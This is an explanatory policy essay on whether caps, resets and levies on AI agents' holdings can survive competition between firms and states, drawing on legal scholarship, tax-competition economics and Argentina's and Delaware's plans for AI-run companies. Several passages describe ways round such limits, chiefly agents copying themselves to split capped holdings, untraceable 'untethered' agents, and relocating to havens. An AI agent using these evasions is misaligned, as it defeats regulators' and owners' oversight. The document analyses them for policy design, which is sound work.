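# Can limits on what AI agents accumulate survive competition between firms and between states?

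## AI agents that hold resources, and the limits proposed for them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on the world, for instance by buying, selling or signing up for services. Some agents already have money to spend, and some researchers expect agents to eventually control a large part of the economy. Proposed limits on what agents can accumulate include a maximum on an agent's holdings, a periodic reset of those holdings to a starting level, and a recurring levy. Competition could undermine any of these limits, because a firm that restrains its agents may lose customers to a firm that does not, and a state that restrains them may lose companies and data centres to a neighbour with looser rules. Whether a limit could survive that pressure depends partly on how an agent acquires resources, who legally owns them, and which resources the limit counts.

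### How an agent comes to control resources

Most of the agents now under discussion consist of a large language model and software that lets the model act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Australia's industry department, describes such an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with the agent's tools, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. An agent that has a payment tool can spend money.

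The simplest source of that money is the owner's account. A person or firm gives the agent a card number or a login to a cloud provider, and the agent spends the owner's money in the owner's name. An agent can also operate a crypto wallet (an "agentic wallet"), approving payments and moving digital assets without a human signing each transaction. Or it can run a company, which has its own bank account, contracts and property.

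Holdings can grow under any of these arrangements. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same hotel room for different users. One gives up the room in exchange for a payment in a currency made for agents, and later spends it on something its user cares about more. Until then, the balance presumably belongs to the user, but the agent decides what happens to it. Below, "accumulation" means growth in the resources an agent controls, whoever legally owns them.

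### Who owns what an agent controls

According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, AI can manage assets in the United States but cannot own them, because no federal or state statute recognises an AI system as a legal actor, and courts attribute whatever it does to a person or a company.

The other is that software can already run a company that owns property. The legal scholar Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, explains how, using the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose founders have wide freedom to write its internal rules:

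1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, which is to say its only owner.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC carries on with no members at all.

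The software owns nothing at any point in this procedure. The LLC owns the servers and money, as companies always have, and the software controls what the LLC does. The two statements are compatible because one is about ownership and the other is about control.

Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, disputes the fourth step, arguing that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. Bayern answers with a variant in which the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both, so that neither ever lacks a member. He adds that one permissive state may be enough, since American states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state that chartered it. Even then, the LLC would remain subject to outside regulation and dissolution, and it would lose lawsuits by default unless it had a way to hire a lawyer. The dispute matters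 little for day-to-day control, because a company with a human owner who never intervenes gives the software much the same freedom.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed through a consensus algorithm. In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill that would create companies that AI agents run entirely, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*.

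### Why some people want limits

Resources help with almost any goal. Arbel and colleagues call their version of this point the resource constraint thesis. They argue that an agent needs money, energy and above all computing power, whether it runs a vending machine or searches for new drugs. It cannot run at all without computing power, and with more of it, the agent can run more copies of itself, each with more memory and more steps of reasoning. An agent with a harmful or mistaken goal can therefore do more damage when it has more resources.

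Another worry is that capable agents could earn more and spend the proceeds on computing power that makes them more capable still. Reid and colleagues call this a capability-wealth feedback loop, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Zhu and others found in experiments that more capable agents got significantly better deals when they negotiated with weaker ones, but the claim that these gains would compound is an extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a related loop, in which AI raises economic output and that output pays for more computing power. That loop runs through firms and whole economies, however, so it offers little evidence about any one agent's wealth.

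Arbel and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If an agent needs resources, a court that can confiscate them has leverage over it, and an agent with a lawful way to grow richer has less to gain from going rogue. By that reasoning, a very tight limit could backfire by leaving the agent with little to lose.

### Cap, reset and levy

Reid and colleagues mention taxation, ceilings, re-allocation and resets as possible remedies when a few agents capture a resource. Proposals to limit accumulation use much the same tools, namely caps, resets and levies. A cap limits what one agent, or one owner's agents together, may hold. A reset returns an agent's holdings to a starting level at fixed intervals. A levy is a recurring charge on an agent's holdings, income or transactions.

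Suppose an agent starts with $100 and doubles its holdings every year. This rate is chosen for easy arithmetic and is not a forecast. The table compares a cap of $400, a reset to $100 every three years, and a 20% levy on year-end holdings.

| End of year | No limit | Cap | Reset | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $200 | $200 | $160 |
| 2 | $400 | $400 | $400 | $256 |
| 3 | $800 | $400 | $100 (just before: $800) | $410 |
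| 4 | $1,600 | $400 | $200 | $655 |
| 5 | $3,200 | $400 | $400 | $1,049 |
| 6 | $6,400 | $400 | $100 (just before: $800) | $1,678 |

The cap stops growth after two years. The reset leaves the agent with the least money in year six, but lets it reach $800 just before each reset, twice what the cap allows. Anyone worried about what an agent could do at its richest would therefore want frequent resets. The levy slows growth but never stops it. Holdings multiply by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 each year instead of 2, so they take about a year and a half to double instead of one year.

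If holdings grow at a yearly rate *g* and the levy takes a share *t*, each year multiplies them by (1 + *g*)(1 − *t*), so they stay constant only when *t* = *g*/(1 + *g*). That levy is 50% for an agent that doubles its money every year and about 9% for one that earns 10% a year. A single rate for all agents is therefore imprecise, since the 20% levy in the table only slows the growth of the faster agent's holdings but would shrink the slower agent's by 12% a year.

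The choice of what to charge matters too. *Position* (2026) argues for "token taxes" on the use of AI, tokens being the small units of text that a language model processes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares such a tax with taxes on capital or computing power and with permits for computers and robots. It finds the token tax the least effective at reducing inequality, because software becomes abundant while the machines it needs stay scarce, so a rising share of income goes to whoever owns the machines. This gives some support to charging agents for the computing power they hold rather than for the text they process, although the comparison concerns inequality between people, not accumulation by agents.

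### The counting problem

A cap per agent limits the total only if the number of agents is also limited. Every figure in the table assumes a single agent, but software is easy to copy. Under the $400 cap, an agent with $800 at the end of the third year is supposed to give up half. Instead, it could start a copy of itself and give the copy $400, which would leave both within the cap. If every agent did the same each year, there would be 16 agents with $400 each by the end of year six. Their combined $6,400 is what a single agent would have had with no cap.

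A reset fails in the same way, because eight copies with $100 each on the reset date have nothing above the starting level to lose. A flat levy on holdings is sturdier. Twenty per cent of 16 small balances comes to the same money as 20% of one large balance, so the collector has to find the balances but need not count the agents. (Exempt small holdings from the levy and that advantage goes.)

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how easily people can multiply agents. Reid and colleagues report that it had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only around 17,000 human principals. That is about 88 agents for each known person. At that ratio, a cap of $400 per agent would let each person hold some $35,000 through their agents. Nobody on Moltbook was trying to evade a cap, so the ratio does not show how many agents owners would create if money were at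 stake.

Counting agents is also hard in principle. One could count models, running instances, single conversations, or groups of instances that work together, and Arbel and colleagues show how each choice fails. In their opening story, a user asks for a faster internet connection. An agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in several cheap open-source agents, most of which disappear when the job is done. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and outsiders cannot identify those goals by inspecting the model's internals.

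They distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties an agent's actions to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identification sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identification is enough to cap the total held by one owner's agents, but capping what each agent holds requires thick identification, which is far harder to achieve.

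### The algorithmic corporation as a counting rule

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership, while AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. A public registry would record each A-corp, its owners and the public keys that match its digital credentials. Whichever AI held the master key could commit the company's assets and issue narrower permissions to other AIs, for example to make purchases of up to $100. A bank or supplier would check an agent's credential against the registry before dealing with it.

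The A-corp scheme counts the registered entities that hold property instead of counting AI agents. Under the proposal, the two counts are expected to converge. If an AI shares its key to an A-corp with AIs that have other goals, they will spend the company's money on those goals. It therefore has reason to share broad authority only with AIs whose aims match its own, and A-corps that choose badly will run out of funds. Each surviving A-corp should behave like one agent, however many AIs work inside it. This prediction rests on economic reasoning, and the registry it depends on does not exist yet.

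Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp mainly to give courts a person or entity to hold liable. They mention limits on size only briefly, as measures voters might choose later: taxes on A-corps' assets, or licences that tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness. A cap could be applied to each A-corp, but it might not stop them from splitting. They argue that an A-corp loses by copying itself, because the copy brings no new assets and the original must give up some of its own. That holds when the original could otherwise keep the money. Under a cap it could not, so the $400 it gives the copy is money it was about to lose anyway.

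They also doubt that AIs would create A-corps in huge numbers, because each one would need registration fees and start-up capital, and because large firms such as AT&T have not spun off millions of subsidiaries to deal with their customers. But AT&T faces no cap on its size. An owner who did would have reason to register a second A-corp as soon as the cap cost more than the registration. A workable cap would therefore have to cover all of one owner's A-corps together, and the scheme's compulsory disclosure of owners would make this possible. The same requirement would exclude the memberless LLC that Bayern describes, which has no owner to whom holdings could be attributed. Owners who register companies in the names of relatives or hired strangers would remain a problem, as they are for tax authorities now.

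### Limits set by firms and limits set by states

A firm can limit its own agents without solving most of these problems, because it controls every agent in its system and can count them. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms set hard limits on how fast an agent acts and how much it consumes in total, and that they cap spending and the number of running agents in case one begins to copy itself without permission. These limits are meant to contain accidents, and they mostly restrict what an agent uses. A firm would give up more by capping what an agent may own or earn for it, and it could lift that cap as soon as it became expensive.

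A state's limit also binds those who would not accept one voluntarily, but the state must then find and count agents that other people run. The works discussed here do not settle whether any state has enacted a cap, reset or levy on agents' holdings. Reid and colleagues, in August 2026, write of correctives that it "may be possible" to establish, and Arbel and colleagues likewise treat taxes and size limits on A-corps as choices for the future, but neither work surveys existing legislation. Ordinary taxes presumably apply to an AI-run company as to any other, but they are meant to raise revenue and do not distinguish companies run by software from those run by people.

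Owners and customers can respond to either kind of limit by complying, moving or hiding. A customer moves by switching from a cautious firm to a less cautious one, and an owner moves by registering the company in another state or renting computing power abroad. An owner hides by spreading holdings over agents that look unrelated, or by running what Cowen and Pearson call an untethered agent, one whose actions nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or institution. Leakage is the share of the limited activity that moves out of the limit's reach instead of complying. Moving can take little effort. If Bayern is right about how American states treat one another's companies, an owner can choose the law that governs an AI-run company's internal affairs without moving any servers, although the states where the company does business can still regulate what it does there.

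## The view that a limit imposed by one state alone will fail

An owner who can put an AI-run company under another state's law by filing papers has an easy answer to a limit at home. Some lawyers and economists believe that this kind of movement defeats almost any rule that one state adopts alone. They wrote about company law, taxes on capital and the future of government, and hardly at all about caps or levies on AI agents, but their arguments fit together into one:

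1. Agents' assets move cheaply. An owner can copy software abroad, transfer money and re-register a company without moving a single person.
2. At least one state gains by hosting them, because a tiny tax on a great deal of imported wealth can bring in more than a normal tax on a little domestic wealth.
3. Agents under no limit grow faster than limited ones, so the states that host them pull ahead even if nobody moves.
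4. A state that keeps its limit therefore loses ground until most of the activity has gone or the legislature repeals the limit. Only a worldwide rule would work.

Evidence could overturn steps 1 to 3. Step 4 follows only if the movement is large or the growth gap lasts.

### Agents' assets move cheaply

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, made the legal case for this claim, building on Bayern's work. He calls a company an algorithmic entity if an algorithm makes its decisions with no human participation. Four features of company law, he argues, leave governments unable to control such companies:

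- An algorithm can lawfully have sole control of most kinds of company in most countries, and not only of American LLCs.
- A company can quickly change the law that governs it by migrating to another state.
- Governments, above all in the United States, cannot find out who controls the companies they charter, so they cannot tell which ones have no human in control.
- States compete to sell company charters. Together with easy migration, this makes it "virtually impossible" for any one government to regulate algorithmic control.

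This rivalry between states to have companies register under their law is called charter competition. It works because nearly every country, according to LoPucki, follows the rule that Bayern relied on within the United States, that a company's home state governs its internal affairs.

A company can move to another state mostly by filing paperwork. It can sell its assets to a new company abroad and dissolve, merge into a foreign company, or convert into one where both states' laws allow it. Delaware and Nevada let a company from outside the United States become a local one while continuing to exist under its original law. The owner of an AI-run company could do this years in advance, then drop the original registration the day its home state adopted a cap. LoPucki checked eight jurisdictions outside the United States, including the Cayman Islands, Germany, India and Switzerland, and found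 at least one way for a company to move in and one way to move out in six of them. China and Japan had neither.

Hiding one's identity was also easy, at least when LoPucki wrote. He recounts a test in which the researcher J. C. Sharman emailed 54 company-formation firms in 22 countries. Seventeen were willing to set up a company without independently checking his identity.

Bayern wrote that legislatures could easily amend their laws if they disliked companies without human controllers. LoPucki replies that legislatures are reluctant to lose registration fees, and that founders would buy the same kind of company from another government. His example is a bill requiring American companies to identify their owners, which had by then been before Congress for nearly a decade. Congress did pass a disclosure law in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from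 it. LoPucki overstated his case by calling such changes "impossible", but the exemption is what his account would lead us to expect.

How much of this applies to a limit on holdings depends on how a state writes the limit. If a cap is part of company law and binds only companies registered in the state, an owner can escape it by re-registering elsewhere, and LoPucki's argument applies in full. If the state instead puts a levy on all computing hardware and bank balances within its borders, whoever owns them, re-registering does not avoid the levy. LoPucki grants that a government can seize any assets that remain in its territory, and that it can make foreign companies follow its rules as a condition of doing business there. He observes that governments have generally not used these powers to override one another's company law, though they could start doing so.

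An owner could escape such a levy only by moving the assets themselves. Money and software are easy to move, but data centres are not. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel argue that even physical capital will become much more mobile once machines can do all human work. They give three reasons.

Capital can move between countries mainly because equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, and its owner can put the next purchase somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one raises its tax, the investor leaves the old equipment there but puts all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that at a return of 5% a year, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one (a little over eight years with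 exact compounding). At a return of 100%, it takes no more than a year (about seven months). Fast depreciation shortens the time further. They cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate, an owner who stopped replacing them in a state with a levy would have only about half their value left there after two years.

Their second reason is that robots would free factories from having to be where skilled workers are. The third is that new technology may let capital operate in international waters or in space, outside any state's jurisdiction.

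Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* makes a similar point about firms that consist entirely of AIs, whose labour could "hop between datacentres". It also lists what holds companies in place today: headquarters, managers, shareholders and the need to do business in major markets. An AI-run company has no managers to relocate, but it still needs customers, who don't move with it.

Trammell and Patel describe a fully automated economy and make no claim about when it will arrive. Until then, the claim that assets move cheaply is strong for registrations, software and money, but weaker for hardware and customers. None of these works measures how many owners leave when one state tightens its rules.

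### Some state gains by hosting them

Easy movement of assets undermines a limit mainly because some other state usually wants them. Economists have studied why in their work on tax competition.

In a standard model, published by Zodrow and Mieszkowski in 1986, many identical localities share a fixed total of capital, which its owners can move freely. Each locality taxes capital to pay for public services. When one raises its rate, some capital leaves. The locality counts that as a loss, although the capital has only moved to other localities and the country as a whole is no poorer. Each locality therefore sets a lower rate than all of them would choose together, and public services are underfunded everywhere.

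The localities in that model are all alike, so none becomes a haven, a state that attracts mobile assets or companies with lighter rules or lower taxes than others. In 1993, Kanbur and Keen modelled two countries of different sizes whose shoppers cross the border for a lower sales tax. They found that the smaller country undercuts the larger one.

For example, suppose a small state taxes a base of $1 billion at 10% and collects $100 million. If it cuts the rate to 1% and this attracts another $20 billion, it collects 1% of $21 billion, or $210 million. A large state with a base of $100 billion collects $10 billion at 10%. If it makes the same cut and attracts the same $20 billion, its revenue falls by $8.8 billion to $1.2 billion.

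In general, a state with a home base *B* that cuts its tax rate from *t*₁ to *t*₂ gains revenue only if it attracts new assets worth more than *B*(*t*₁/*t*₂ − 1). For a cut from 10% to 1%, that is nine times the home base. The small state needs more than $9 billion of new assets and the large one more than $900 billion, which may exceed what is available.

Charter competition follows the same logic. LoPucki quotes the legal scholar Roberta Romano, who observed that registration fees are insignificant in a national government's budget, so it is far less eager to please companies than a small state such as Delaware. In the mid-2000s, these fees and related taxes supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue, and Inference Magazine puts the more recent share at about a third.

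Charters are an unusually favourable case for this view, however, because an entry in a register costs the state almost nothing. Registering AI-run companies would be just as cheap, but hosting their computing takes chips and a great deal of electricity. A small state could not absorb $20 billion of data centres as easily as $20 billion of registrations.

A haven's gains can also be short-lived. If a second small state offers 0.5% and the $20 billion moves again, the first collects only 1% of its own $1 billion, or $10 million, which is a tenth of what it collected before it cut its rate. This doesn't help the state with the limit, because the owners can still use the second haven.

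Other states can punish a haven as well. Trammell and Patel give the example of the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, through which the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they did not report their American account holders. They credit it with making Switzerland give up its banking secrecy. They argue that such pressure costs little because havens have small economies, since a country's output depends mainly on its population and technology. Full automation would change that. The country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and it could then threaten anyone who tried to sanction it.

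That last possibility is the most speculative part of the argument. It assumes growth far beyond anything on record, and that the large states would do nothing while the haven was still small enough to pressure. Theory and the history of company charters both support the more modest claim that some small state will find it profitable to undercut a limit. How profitable depends on how much moves for each point of difference in the rate, which has to be measured.

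### Unlimited agents grow faster

Even if no owner ever moved, a levy would gradually shift the balance between states. As an illustration, suppose that agents under a levy start with 90% of all agents' holdings, that the rest have 10%, and that both groups earn the same return. The levied group's holdings then grow more slowly by the levy rate *t*. Whatever the return, the ratio of its holdings to the other group's falls from 9 to 9e^(−*tT*) after *T* years. The two groups are equal when *T* = ln(9)/*t*, or about 2.2 divided by the levy rate.

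| Levy rate | Years until the two groups are equal | Years the state keeps its lead if it reinvests three quarters of the proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 55 | 220 |
| 11% | 20 | 80 |
| 20% | 11 | 44 |

In the last column, the state reinvests three quarters of the proceeds in domestic agents that earn the same return and pay the same levy. Only a quarter of the levy then slows the state's growth, so its lead lasts four times as long. If the state instead keeps that money in a public fund that pays no levy and reinvests all its earnings, the other side never catches up. The levy takes each dollar only once, and three quarters of that dollar keeps growing at the full rate, so the ratio settles at 6.75 to one. How the state uses the money can therefore matter more than the levy's rate. The levy holds back the state's growth if people consume the proceeds, but mainly changes who owns that growth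 if the state invests most of them.

If a cap stops agents' holdings from growing, rivals catch up at their full growth rate. Capped agents that start with 90% of all holdings would lose their lead in about 12 years to rivals that grow by 20% a year, or in just over three years to rivals that double every year.

The 4% in the table comes from Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics institute. They imagine a distant stage at which an AI entity owns all capital and spends part of its output on goals of its own. Taxes on wages and on human consumption would then raise very little, so the government has to tax the AI's capital directly. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. The derivation goes like this:

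1. Capital of *K* turns into *AK* over a year, counting whatever capital survives. The AI spends a fixed fraction on its own goals and keeps the rest, *γAK*.
2. The government takes a share *τ* of what the AI keeps, and people consume all of it.
3. The remainder, (1 − *τ*)*γAK*, is next year's capital. The tax is therefore a levy on the whole stock and not just on the year's gain.
4. People count satisfaction a year from now as worth *β* times the same satisfaction today. Their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so a 1% increase is worth the same to them however rich they are.
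5. Adding up all future years, the part of their welfare that depends on the tax is ln(*τ*)/(1 − *β*) + *β* ln(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *β*)². The first term is the gain from a bigger share each year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The sum is greatest when *τ* = 1 − *β*.

With *β* at 0.96, the best rate is 4%, the rate at which people discount the future. The AI's productivity and patience do not affect this result, but they matter if people are less willing to put off consumption than logarithmic utility implies. In one such case, where capital grows by 20% a year before tax, Korinek and Lockwood get a best rate of about 11%.

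Neither figure shows what one state could charge on its own, because the model has a single government and capital cannot move elsewhere. The model also assumes that the AI spends the same fraction of its output whatever the tax rate. The tax is meant to support human consumption, not to keep the AI small. Capital that would grow by 20% a year still grows by about 15% under a 4% levy. Stopping its growth would take a levy of about 17%, and the agents that paid it would be in the same position as capped ones, with about 12 years before their rivals drew level.

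All these figures also assume that the return stays the same however much capital agents accumulate. The economist Brian Albrecht disputes this in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel. He points out that capital grows without end only if the next machine always earns more than it costs to own. Savers want perhaps 3% to 5% a year for waiting, and AI hardware may lose another 30% of its value a year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete. The next machine would therefore always have to earn at least 33% a year, however much wealth had accumulated. Fast progress makes machines better substitutes for workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return investors need.

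If returns diminish, a state that imposes a levy loses only part of its lead. Suppose, again as an illustration, that quadrupling the amount of capital halves the return on it. Without a levy, investors stop adding capital when its return falls to 33%. With a 4% levy, they stop at 37%, and the state ends up with (33/37)², or about four fifths, of the capital it would otherwise have had. A lead of nine to one shrinks to about seven to one and stays there. Even a 20% levy leaves the state ahead by about three and a half to one.

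The claim that unlimited agents eventually overtake limited ones depends on whether returns to capital fall as it accumulates. Both sides largely agree about the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Under those conditions, returns fall as capital accumulates. They expect this to change when machines no longer need workers beside them. Albrecht accepts that machines may replace workers more easily, but regards endless accumulation as an extreme case with many stages before it. Current data cannot settle the disagreement because it concerns a future economy. For the next decade or so, diminishing returns seem the safer assumption, in which case a modest levy would not fail merely because it slowed growth.

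### The limit drives activity away, or the state repeals it

A state could accept some loss and keep its limit anyway, as states do with many other laws. Anyone who predicts repeal therefore has to explain why a government would give in.

One explanation comes from the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, the idea that people could lose control of their societies through many small changes, without AI suddenly seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes it to 2025 work by Kulveit and others and by Kasirzadeh. On this hypothesis, economies and governments have served human interests because they needed people to function. When machines do the work better or more cheaply, competition pushes institutions to use them, and the institutions then have less reason to look after people. A state that limits its use of machines to protect its citizens' role risks falling behind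 states that do not.

A proponent of the hypothesis, in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, lists reasons states have depended on their people: human officials do the thinking, human soldiers and police provide the force, and citizens can revolt or vote. The proponent predicts that all of these will weaken at about the same time as labour's share of income falls. The hypothesis is not specifically about limits on agents' holdings, but it applies to them too. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI-run companies has more to fear from those companies leaving than from voters who like the cap.

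LoPucki describes a more direct route, through political spending. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that companies have a constitutional right to spend money to influence elections. A profitable AI-run company could use that right to oppose any rule on such companies, and if its owners were anonymous, it could do so without voters knowing that an AI ran it.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about domestic politics, provided that democracy lasts, because a government would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and because people tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. They expect the main obstacles to come from abroad.

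*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. If progress stalled for ten years, the pressure on a state with a limit would ease too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if AIs earned good incomes, people could easily tax them at more than 50% and share out the proceeds. Humanity as a whole may be able to do this, but separate states collect taxes, and one that charged 50% while its neighbour charged 5% would face the same problem as any state that imposes a limit alone. The objection works only if states act together or if the income cannot easily move.

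The prediction that a state will repeal its limit is therefore about politics, and there is less evidence for it than for movement or undercutting. The American disclosure law is one case of retreat, but it concerned information about owners rather than a tax or a cap.

### Only a worldwide rule would work

Trammell and Patel reach this conclusion from a concern about inequality between people. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital loses value when there are too few workers to use it. Once machines can replace workers, that correction disappears, and almost everything eventually belongs to those who start out richest and save the most. A steeply progressive tax on capital would then be essentially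 the only way to contain inequality, and it would have to be global because capital can move between countries. They call the hope of achieving this "tenuous", and it depends largely on AI making it easier for states to monitor one another and commit to punishing defectors.

LoPucki's remedies are no less ambitious. He wants direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, disclosure of every company's owners, and automated, real-time tracing of money across borders. The last would require changes to treaties, which he doubts governments can make in time.

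Albrecht argues that workers would bear the cost of a capital tax even if every country charged the same rate. Owners could not avoid the tax by moving capital, but they could still avoid it by saving less and consuming more. Investors would then build fewer machines until the return before tax had risen enough to cover the tax. Firms would pay more for capital, and wages would fall because workers had less equipment to work with. Capital owners would end up with the same return after tax as before.

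This is a serious objection to a tax meant to help workers. It counts for less against a limit on what AI agents accumulate, because such a limit is partly meant to prevent machines from being built. The fall in wages is then a drawback of the limit, not proof that it has failed. Albrecht's reasoning is more damaging to a levy that one state imposes alone. That state's workers would still lose equipment and wages, but investors would build many of the missing machines in another country, so the world's total would shrink much less.

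Whether a limit has failed also depends on what it was for. Suppose a fifth of agents' holdings leave a state after it introduces a levy. The state still collects money from the rest and slows their growth, which may be all it intended. But if the levy was meant to prevent any agent anywhere from becoming rich enough to be dangerous, it fails if even one such agent emerges in a haven. The case for a worldwide rule is therefore much stronger for limits meant to prevent a global danger than for limits meant to raise revenue or spread wealth at home.

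A worldwide rule would also have to overcome the incentive for states to profit as havens. Each state that joins leaves owners with fewer places to go, so the last state outside can expect to attract more of whatever can still move.

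## The view that states should compete to host AI-run companies

LoPucki saw charter competition as a reason governments would lose control of AI-run companies. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and officials in Delaware see it as an opportunity. Both governments have proposed laws that would let AI agents run companies. Supporters argue that such companies will appear whatever any one state does, that a legal form makes them easier to control, and that the first state to offer one will win the business.

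### The case for hosting them

Backers of Delaware's plan argue that "autonomous commerce", meaning business that AI agents conduct without people, has already begun. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's review of the plan, they believe the only choice left is between rules written for AI-run companies and no structured supervision at all. If American states do nothing, they argue, the agents may do business through infrastructure abroad, where American regulators can hardly reach them. "It is coming, and the solution is not ignoring it," Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, said on a call-in show, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*.

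On this view, a legal form helps because regulators can act against a registered company. The company has its own name and property. A court can order it to pay damages or a fine, officials can seize its assets if it doesn't pay, and the state can dissolve it. None of this applies to software that trades through an anonymous crypto wallet. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), Milei argued on social media that regulators would find it easier to deal with a named company than with software nobody answers for.

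In return, the owner gets limited liability, so they can normally lose only the money they put into the company. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* summarises an op-ed in which Milei credits this kind of protection with making the Industrial Revolution possible. He also cites *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case about a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose rules run as software on a blockchain. A federal court in California found that the DAO could count as a general partnership, which would leave its members without limited liability. The protection is probably the main reason an owner would register an AI-run company, so a state that wants to see these companies has to make the protection attractive.

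Revenue is another reason for states to compete. Fees and taxes from more than two million companies bring Delaware over $2 billion, and Fasken notes that Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has indicated that revenue from AI-run companies is part of the reason for the plan. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this". TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that the investor Mark Cuban advised any governor who wants more revenue that "First to market makes a killing."

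Argentina offers investors a company form for AI, a low corporate tax rate, and a promise not to regulate AI itself.

### What the Argentine bill provides

The bill, designed by deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger, would replace a general companies law from 1972. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the bill's article 14, which defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Companies of any type can qualify. They would have to include "Automated" in their names, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. An automated company would be liable with its own assets for harm its systems do to others.

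As with Bayern's LLC, the company rather than the software would hold the rights, debts and property, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text let AI agents fill the board of directors.

The bill also makes the DAO a separate company type. A DAO would run wholly or partly by itself, under rules in its founding document or its software, and its members could hold their shares as crypto tokens. Keeping records on a blockchain would not be enough for a company to qualify.

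Even a DAO would need some people. According to legal analyses that The Next Web cites, it must have a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply, and a human promoter who is liable without limit for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter might not have to pay debts the DAO takes on later, which could be far larger.

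Milei's op-ed adds that shareholders could choose any corporate governance law, as long as they disclosed who ultimately owns the company. An Argentine company could apparently change the law that governs it without leaving the Argentine register, whereas the companies LoPucki describes had to migrate to do so.

### The bill's path through the Senate

The government submitted the bill in May 2026. A Senate committee first discussed it in late June, with Sturzenegger present, and did not return to it until August. La Nación's *Senado* reports that at the August session Ricardo Nissen, the former companies regulator, said the bill's main purpose was that business owners should answer for nothing. Matías Alvarez, who heads the government's financial intelligence unit, said the bill would give officials direct and unrestricted access to monitor and trace companies. His testimony supports the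 claim that registration makes companies visible, but he was speaking about companies in general and on behalf of the government that wrote the bill.

On 19 August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced a retreat, telling the committee that automated companies would need humans who answer for them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). But she also described the change as requiring the company's management to include at least one *legal* person able to control automated systems. A legal person can be a company, so one AI-run company could supervise another unless the law requires a human somewhere along the chain. Bayern's pair of LLCs, each the other's only member, shows how owners might use such a gap. The senators had not settled the wording when Bullrich spoke.

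Opposition continued in September. More than thirty civil-society organisations asked the Senate to delete the automated company and the DAO from the bill, according to C5N's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs*. They objected that a legal representative would be formally responsible for decisions made by software. The Argentine Industrial Union, a leading business association, also wanted both forms removed, although the bill was meant to attract business. Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas* reports that a judge and a prosecutor warned that nobody could be held legally responsible for a fraud without an identifiable human.

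By late September the bill had stalled. Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* reported that the companies registry had put some of the bill's less contentious ideas into force by resolution, including simpler registration and capital paid in crypto-assets. The changes the article lists would help any company and do not include provisions for automated companies or DAOs.

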